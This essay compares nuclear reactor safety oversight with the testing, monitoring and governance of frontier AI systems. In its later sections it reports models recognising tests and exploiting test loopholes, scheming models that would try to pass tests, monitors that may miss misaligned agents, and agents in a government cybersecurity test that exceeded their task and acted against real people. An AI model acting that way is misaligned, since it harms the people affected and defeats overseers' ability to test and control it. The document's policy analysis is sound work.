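The last row is the fleet imagined in *Toward an Acceptable Nuclear Future* (Weinberg, 1977), in which the world has given up fossil fuels and draws most of its energy from 5,000 enormous reactors. To grow from 400 to 5,000 reactors without more frequent accidents, the industry would have to make each reactor 12.5 times safer. *The future of nuclear energy* (Weinberg, 1981) therefore made a further reduction in accident probability a condition of any major commitment to nuclear power.

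His 1977 paper also proposed grouping nuclear plants together, with resident inspectors and a stronger International Atomic Energy Agency. His paper *Beyond the Technological Fix* argued that confining nuclear energy to a few large sites could be a first step towards the permanent institutions it needed. A few large sites are easier to guard and to staff with experts, but Fukushima exposed a drawback, since one tsunami can hit several reactors at the same site.

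### How good were the estimates?

In 1972 the AEC commissioned the first serious estimate of how often reactor accidents would happen. A team under Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology listed the combinations of failures that could melt a core, estimated the probability of each failure, and combined the probabilities. The NRC describes the resulting *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 as the world's first full-scale probabilistic risk assessment. The study estimated the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year.

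Critics objected that nobody could list every path to an accident, and a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama was a recent example. In March 1975 a technician using a lighted candle to look for air leaks set fire to the insulation around some electrical cables. The fire burned for seven hours and nearly disabled one reactor's safety equipment, because supposedly separate systems depended on cables that ran close together. Few engineers would have thought to list this kind of common-cause failure.

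The NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979, two months before Three Mile Island. But the study's list of hazards was arguably more useful than its final risk estimate, because it identified small leaks and human error as major dangers while most officials were worrying about breaks in large pipes.

By 2026 the world's power reactors had run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. How often their cores have been damaged depends on what one counts:

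- Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima make three accidents, or one per 6,700 reactor-years.
- Fukushima melted three cores, so counting reactors gives five, or one per 4,000.
- Adding partial melting at early and experimental power reactors, such as the one near Detroit, brings the total to about ten, or one per 2,000.

A frequency of one accident per 10,000 reactor-years would predict two accidents over this period, and three or more would happen by chance about a third of the time, so the actual total of three is not surprising. Rasmussen's estimate of one per 20,000 would predict one accident, and three or more would happen only about 8% of the time. However, his figure was for American water-cooled reactors, and Chernobyl was a very different design. It took 20,000 reactor-years of operation to learn even that the estimates were too optimistic for the world as a whole, but not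 wildly so.

### The American record since 1979

No American power reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island, in more than 4,500 reactor-years. This is only weak evidence that reactors became safer. If the frequency of meltdowns had stayed at one in 10,000 reactor-years, there would still have been about a 64% chance of having none in 4,500 reactor-years. With 95% confidence, the record rules out only frequencies higher than about one in 1,500 reactor-years.

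Smaller events are better evidence because there are more of them. A typical American reactor had about seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year in 1980 and less than one a year by the 2000s. Reactors' output also rose, from under 60% of capacity in 1980 to about 90% after 2000, so better safety did not make them less reliable. *Changing Business as Usual* gives INPO part of the credit. How much INPO contributed is hard to determine because, over the same years, the NRC was tightening its rules, operators were gaining experience, and owners earned more when their plants ran without interruption.

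The NRC now rates reactors by their performance and the seriousness of any problems its inspectors find. The NRC (2026) put 90 of 95 reactors in the highest category for 2025, and the American Nuclear Society's *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026) lists 85 of 94 in that category for the year before. The accuracy of these ratings depends on the inspections. The NRC considered the owner of Davis-Besse a good performer until workers found the hole in the reactor's lid.

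Overseeing reactors was also easier than Weinberg expected, because the fleet stopped growing. In 1981 he counted about 500 large reactors worldwide that were running or due to start soon. There are still fewer than 450. Nobody knows whether these institutions could have kept a fleet of 5,000 safe.

### Why reactors became so expensive

Walker and Wellock compare two plants in New England:

| | Yankee Rowe | Seabrook |
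|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 175 megawatts | 1,150 megawatts |
| Applied for a construction permit | 1956 | 1973 |
| Received an operating licence | 1960 | 1990 |
| Cost | $39 million | More than $6 billion |

Seabrook cost about 23 times as much per unit of capacity. General inflation accounts for a factor of about 4.4, so the real cost was roughly five times as high.

People who blame regulation have a good case. The AEC was in a hurry, and it let companies start building before they had finished the design or settled every safety question. When the rules later changed, builders had to redo finished work. After Three Mile Island, the NRC granted no full-power licences until August 1980, while the owners of nearly complete plants went on paying interest.

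Regulation was not the only cause. Utilities had moved to much larger and more complicated plants before they understood them. Interest rates were very high around 1980, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than utilities had forecast. Utilities placed their last orders in 1978, before the accident that brought in the strictest rules. South Korea also licenses and inspects its reactors, but it reduced building costs by repeating similar designs. This suggests that frequent changes to rules and designs did more damage than the existence of a regulator.

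Some of the obstacles came from state governments rather than the NRC. Seabrook was delayed partly because the governor of Massachusetts refused, after Chernobyl, to help plan evacuations across the state border. New York also refused to help plan evacuations for the Shoreham plant on Long Island. The NRC licensed Shoreham for low-power operation, but its owner eventually agreed with the state never to run it commercially.

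Leaving reactors unbuilt also did harm, because utilities burned coal instead, and coal pollution kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does. In the blog post *TMI Lessons*, Devanney complains that the reforms after Three Mile Island rearranged the organisation chart without giving the NRC any reason to care about cheap, clean electricity. This objection applies to any safety regulator, including one for AI, because the public can see an accident that officials failed to prevent, but hardly anyone can identify the people who would have benefited from a product that officials delayed.

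### The reforms of 2024 and 2025

Congress and the president have recently tried to correct this. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required the NRC to rewrite its mission so that licensing would not unnecessarily limit the use or benefits of nuclear power. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which ordered the agency to revise its regulations and to decide on new reactors within 18 months, about as long as the overworked AEC spent on a construction permit in 1970.

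*Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, a July 2026 report by Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues for the energy policy group EIRP, finds that the reforms have made the NRC more efficient. It also warns that further changes could undermine public confidence unless they are carefully targeted. Speed is easier to measure than safety, and a weaker rule might take decades to cause an accident. Trump's dismissal of NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson in June 2025 has also put the agency's independence in question.

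In a sense, the United States has moved slightly back towards the 1954 arrangement, under which the AEC both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The NRC does not have to promote nuclear power, but it must now consider the benefits.

### Reactors and AI systems

Belfield thinks the nuclear analogy suits the training of frontier models fairly well, because training depends on huge, visible data centres that few companies can afford. The comparison becomes less convincing once a model is finished:

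| | Power reactors | Frontier AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Adding one more | Takes years and billions of dollars | Takes moments, if a computer is free |
| Location | A fixed site, where an inspector can have an office | Any suitable data centre, and anywhere at all once the weights are public |
| Changes | Slow, and major ones need the regulator's approval | New models every few months, with updates in between |
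| Understanding | Engineers can calculate how fast fuel heats up without cooling | Developers cannot reliably predict behaviour from the weights |

The cooling tests in Idaho surprised engineers even though the physics was known. But the engineers knew which quantities to measure and could build a better experiment. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, thinks AI resembles nuclear technology in its possible consequences but spreads so much faster that its oversight must work at "software speed".

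A developer could withdraw every copy of a defective AI model from its customers in a day, provided it had not published the weights. This is one advantage copies have over nuclear plants, whose owners had to improve fire protection plant by plant after the Browns Ferry fire, which took years.

Some lessons from nuclear oversight also apply to AI. The AEC lost the public's trust partly because it promoted the industry it regulated, and the US government's main centre for testing AI models belongs to the Commerce Department, whose job includes promoting American industry. The AEC also fell behind when its caseload grew twelve times as fast as its staff, and the number of AI systems is growing much faster than the number of reactors ever did. What engineers learned from the stuck valve in Ohio could have helped the operators in Pennsylvania, if anyone had made sure it reached them. Kierans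 and colleagues caution that developers may overlook similar warnings when they use their most advanced models internally, out of regulators' sight.

INPO is the part of the nuclear system that AI companies might most like to copy. *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, an October 2026 opinion article by Bhardwaj, argues that the largest AI developers are now hostages of one another, as nuclear operators are, and that nuclear self-regulation offers them a blueprint. There are about a dozen frontier developers, few enough for their chief executives to meet as a group.

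AI developers would have more to hide from one another than nuclear utilities did. In 1979 most American utilities had a local monopoly, so a company lost nothing by teaching its neighbour to run a reactor safely. AI developers sell to the same customers, and some of what they know about controlling a model also helps make it more useful. An accident at one company might frighten people away from all AI, as Bhardwaj expects, or it might send them to a competitor. If customers mostly switched, the developers would not be hostages in Rees's sense, and a bad grade given in private would worry them much less.

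An AI version of INPO would also have no equivalent of the NRC's power to shut a plant or the insurer's power to withdraw cover, unless governments and insurers provided one. It could not keep INPO's two-year inspection timetable, because a reactor changes little in two years but a developer may replace its main model several times. Inspectors would have to concentrate on how the company tests, monitors and withdraws its models, because the model they examined could be out of use before they finished their report.

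## Whether an outside body could test and monitor deployed systems

An inspectorate with the power to shut down AI systems, as the NRC can shut down reactors, would still need to know which systems were dangerous. It might be unable to find out because it had no legal right to inspect them, because it lacked staff and computers, or because nobody yet knew how to test them reliably. A legislature can solve the first two problems by granting powers and money, but it can't solve the third by passing a law.

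### What a test before release measures

Evaluators mostly run two kinds of test on a new model. A capability test measures whether the model can do something dangerous, such as find a hole in a bank's security. A propensity test measures how often it misbehaves when it has the chance, for example by sending a refund request that its owner has not approved.

Once every new model scores close to 100% on a capability benchmark, the scores no longer show which model is more dangerous, and experts have to write a harder benchmark. Researchers call this saturation. The Council on Foreign Relations lists it among several reasons why there is no settled science of testing frontier models. Another is that a certificate describes a model on one day, while the system keeps changing. A dot that gains access to its owner's bank account in March is riskier than it was when an evaluator tested it in January,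 even if the weights are identical.

Models can also distort their own test results. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reported that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests. A model can look more capable than it is if it exploits a loophole, and safer than it is if it recognises the test.

An inconclusive test can still be useful. In 2025 several companies could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons, so they released the models with extra safeguards. A regulator could require the same caution, but the uncertainty behind it is a scientific obstacle.

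### Three thousand clean runs

Suppose an evaluator watches a dot handle 3,000 purchases, and it waits for its owner's approval every time. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a perfect result is:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

This comes to 5% when p is about one in 1,000, so at 95% confidence the test rules out only failure rates above that. Statisticians approximate this limit with the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of clean runs.

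If dots then handle 10 million purchases, as many as 10,000 could go wrong despite the perfect test. The table shows how much more testing would help, assuming that each run takes ten minutes and the evaluator does 1,000 at a time:

| Runs without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures at that rate in 10 million purchases | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 30 minutes |
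| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 5 hours |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 2 days |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 10 | 3 weeks |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 | 7 months |

An evaluator with 30 days, the most that the June executive order allows, could get as far as the fourth row, which would cost $3 million at $1 a run. Cost is the main obstacle to testing for unapproved refund requests, and ten failures in 10 million would probably be acceptable anyway. But even one catastrophe in 10 million would be unacceptable, and no evaluator could run enough samples to rule out that rate before the model was out of date.

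The calculation also assumes that the test runs are varied and resemble real use. If the 3,000 runs consist of 30 exercises repeated 100 times each, they may provide little more evidence than 30 runs would, because copies of one model tend to fail on the same exercise. Thirty runs without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of nearly 10%. The choice of exercises matters even more. Anthropic's models attacked real systems far more often in cybersecurity tests than in the company's transcripts as a whole, so an evaluator who sampled restaurant bookings would almost certainly have found no attacks. Nobody has a reliable way to list in advance the circumstances in which a model will fail.

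A good result for one agent also doesn't guarantee a good result for thousands, since groups can behave differently from their members. An evaluator could test 1,000 agents together, but after release they will also meet agents that other companies haven't built yet. This obstacle is also scientific. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, lists evaluating interacting agents among the remaining research gaps.

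### An accident at a government tester

Testing AI systems for dangerous abilities is itself dangerous, even when a government body does it. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body set up in 2023, tests frontier models before release. In August 2026 it disclosed that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that staff had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it.

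The institute paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests. It then restricted internet access, began to monitor tests as they ran and reconsidered their design. By 1 October it could resume most of its work. These precautions require money and staff time, which a government can supply. But they also make tests less realistic, so the tests may be less useful for judging what an attacker could do, and a model may more easily recognise that it is being tested.

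### Access on the developer's terms

Outside evaluators generally see what a developer chooses to show them. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, companies grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements.

The US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and works through agreements with companies. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing before release. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements from 2024, which CAISI had since renegotiated, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Meta was not among these five companies.

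Britain also relies on companies' consent. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until the US government had tested them. An official said this was "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. A British law could require companies to submit their models before selling them in Britain, but it could not stop the US government from forbidding the transfer. For most countries, then, part of the legal obstacle is in another country's law.

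The European Union has gone furthest in removing this obstacle. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, and can fine a provider that refuses. But an evaluator who can only send the model questions will learn less than one who can also read its reasoning, switch off its safeguards and search the developer's records of past incidents.

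Good access doesn't guarantee that anyone will use the test results. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the US centre seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the model went offline in June. The decision to block the model came from a struggle for influence among the president's advisers and business leaders, and the centre's tests apparently had little effect on that decision. Congress could change this by requiring officials to base any such order on published technical findings.

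### Systems that never reach a customer

Rules that take effect when a company releases a model don't cover models it uses only internally. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face breach ran on an internal research model, so a requirement to test models only before release would not have applied to that model.

In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect AI companies to use their most advanced systems internally before selling them, and never to sell some of them. A system that can do AI research helps its developer build the next one, and the developer may gain more by keeping the system to itself than by selling it to rivals. Internal systems may also have fewer safeguards than commercial ones and more access to the company's code and computers.

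In 2025 Stix and colleagues wrote that governance of internal deployment "appears absent", but they also reviewed more than 20 American and European legal texts and found that a court could read "deploy" in most of them to include internal use. Some of the texts said so explicitly. A developer would probably contest a broad reading, so legislators would do better to state that internal use is covered. California law goes some way towards this by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

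Other industries show that a government can regulate a hazard that nobody sells. An American laboratory must register before it may keep anthrax, for instance. For AI, Stix and colleagues propose that companies:

- test for *scheming*, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, before they use a system internally;
- restrict which staff can use it, and for what;
- set up a board to oversee internal use;
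- share information about its abilities and safeguards with selected officials;
- plan for emergencies together with the government.

The main obstacle is legal, because officials cannot examine a system they don't know exists. A law would also need to state clearly when it begins to apply, since developers try out unfinished versions of a model many times during training. It could apply from when a model can first change code or run experiments without a person approving each step. Testing for scheming would remain a scientific problem, because a model that schemes well would try to pass the test.

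### Tracing an agent after release

Suppose a shop receives 10,000 refund requests from AI agents in an hour, and half of them include forged receipts. The shop needs to know whether the cause is a fault in one model or a criminal with many agents. An *agent identifier*, a digitally signed label on each request, would identify the agent and the company responsible for it. An *activity log* would record what each agent did and what instructions it had received. With both, an investigator could trace a forged receipt to a particular instance, and the developer could suspend that instance or every copy of the same model.

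Neither is well established across companies. Reid and colleagues name agent identity standards as another gap. *NIST Receives $55 Million for AI Safety Standards and Research* (Almeida, 2026) reports that the US testing centre launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, covering identity as well as security. Microsoft's Agent 365 shows that agents can be registered on a large scale, but it is not a public directory where a shop could look up a stranger's dot.

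Reid and colleagues' description of three kinds of setting helps explain how far identifiers could reach:

- **One organisation governs all the agents.** It can give each of them an identifier, read every log and shut any of them down.
- **Several organisations share rules, as in an online marketplace.** The marketplace can refuse entry to agents without identifiers, but it cannot look inside its members' systems.
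- **Agents meet on the open internet.** No central authority can make them identify themselves.

In the third setting, a criminal could leave the label off. Shops might then treat unlabelled agents with suspicion, much as web browsers warn people about sites without a valid certificate. Labels would still make labelled agents easier to trace when they go wrong.

The technology for signing messages is mature, so the obstacles to identifiers are mostly legal and financial. Companies have to agree on a standard or have one imposed on them, and somebody has to pay to run it. Logs raise another legal problem because a dot's log could contain its owner's emails and bank statements. A government archive of such logs would be a powerful surveillance tool. It would be safer to leave the logs with the companies and let investigators obtain particular records after an incident.

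Noticing trouble while it is happening is harder. No human staff could read every agent's log, so companies increasingly use another AI model as a monitor. It reads an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, and can block a harmful step before it takes effect. However, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, found that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. A law could require every developer to run a monitor, but whether the monitor catches a misaligned agent is a scientific question.

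### What to report and when to recall

Incident reporting is probably the easiest of these tasks to require by law, and California and the EU already do so. It is harder to decide what must be reported. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found that laws and experts define "loss of control" differently. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would include an AI system that acts contrary to its instructions, which might cover a dot that orders the wrong shoes. An expert statement from Singapore covers only cases with no clear path to regaining control, which would exclude the Hugging Face breach. California requires a loss of control to be reported only if it kills or injures someone, so the breach might not have qualified under that heading either.

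Stix and colleagues suggest three degrees of loss of control: *deviation*, which causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain; *bounded* loss of control, which does great damage and is hard to contain; and *strict* loss of control, which is permanent and as severe as human extinction. A reporting law could use the first two. Developers might report every bounded case within a day or so and send monthly totals of deviations by model and type of failure. The totals would matter because minor failures can give warning of serious ones, as the stuck valve at Davis-Besse did before Three Mile Island.

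A regulator that learned of a serious defect might want to recall the model. If the developer has not published the weights, the obstacle is again legal. A law would have to specify who can order a recall and on what evidence. It should probably also cover what happens to hospitals and other customers that depend on the model, since a sudden shutdown could also do harm.

### Weights that anyone can download

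No regulator can recall a model once its developer has published the weights. People can keep copies on their own computers, run them without logs or identifiers, and retrain them to remove the safeguards.

The AI Security Institute found that two Chinese models with downloadable weights, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If a regulator blocked a closed model because it was too good at hacking, a model with similar abilities might be free to download within about half a year. The delay would still give banks and software companies some time to fix weaknesses in their systems.

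One advantage of downloadable models for oversight is that anyone can test them without the developer's permission. According to NIST, the US testing centre assessed GLM-5.2, although none of the centre's testing agreements announced in May is with the model's Chinese developer, Z.ai. Such an assessment can warn people about a model, but it doesn't remove the copies they have already downloaded.

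A country can require its own developers to pass tests before they publish a model's weights, but it has no such legal power over foreign developers. After publication, a law can cover only some of the places where people get and run the model. It could require download sites to remove the weights and cloud companies to check who rents the powerful computers that the largest models need, but those checks would not affect someone who already has both the weights and the computers. Researchers would have to invent safeguards that survive retraining, and nobody has yet shown that any will withstand a determined user.

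### Staff, pay and speed

The US testing centre has a small budget for its task. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts it at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts it at $15 million. METR's $400,000 of computing for the Hugging Face investigation would have used 3% to 4% of the centre's annual budget, and the three million test runs in the earlier example would use 20% to 30%.

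Estimates of the centre's needs are several times higher. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up a larger centre with secure computers. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to give the centre a basis in law, thinks it probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. At its revenue rate for the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic takes in $100 million about every 13 hours, so a modest fee on the largest developers could fund the centre.

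Britain has spent more. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the AI Security Institute. The institute has recruited more than 100 technical staff, and most of its job offers are between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, plus a generous pension. Frontier developers can pay senior researchers several times as much, but the institute's recruitment suggests that a government can attract capable people without matching those salaries.

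The EU's AI Office has stronger legal powers than either. When the European Commission launched it in 2024, it planned for more than 140 staff, including lawyers, economists and administrators as well as technical specialists. The office also has to carry out much of the rest of the AI Act, so only some of these staff would test frontier models.

The American centre has problems that money would not solve. It still has no permanent head. It has also stopped publishing its assessments, and in August members of Congress began asking why. ABC News reports that officials at the centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress the centre's findings to please the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring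 it more money. A law could give the director a fixed term and require the centre to publish its results, with exceptions for dangerous details.

Speed is a harder problem to solve. An evaluator may get a new model only weeks before its release. More computers would shorten the test runs, but experts would still need time to design tests for unfamiliar abilities and interpret unexpected results. An agency could gain some of that time by examining models during training, as Amodei's embedded evaluators would, but it would need legal authority or each developer's consent.
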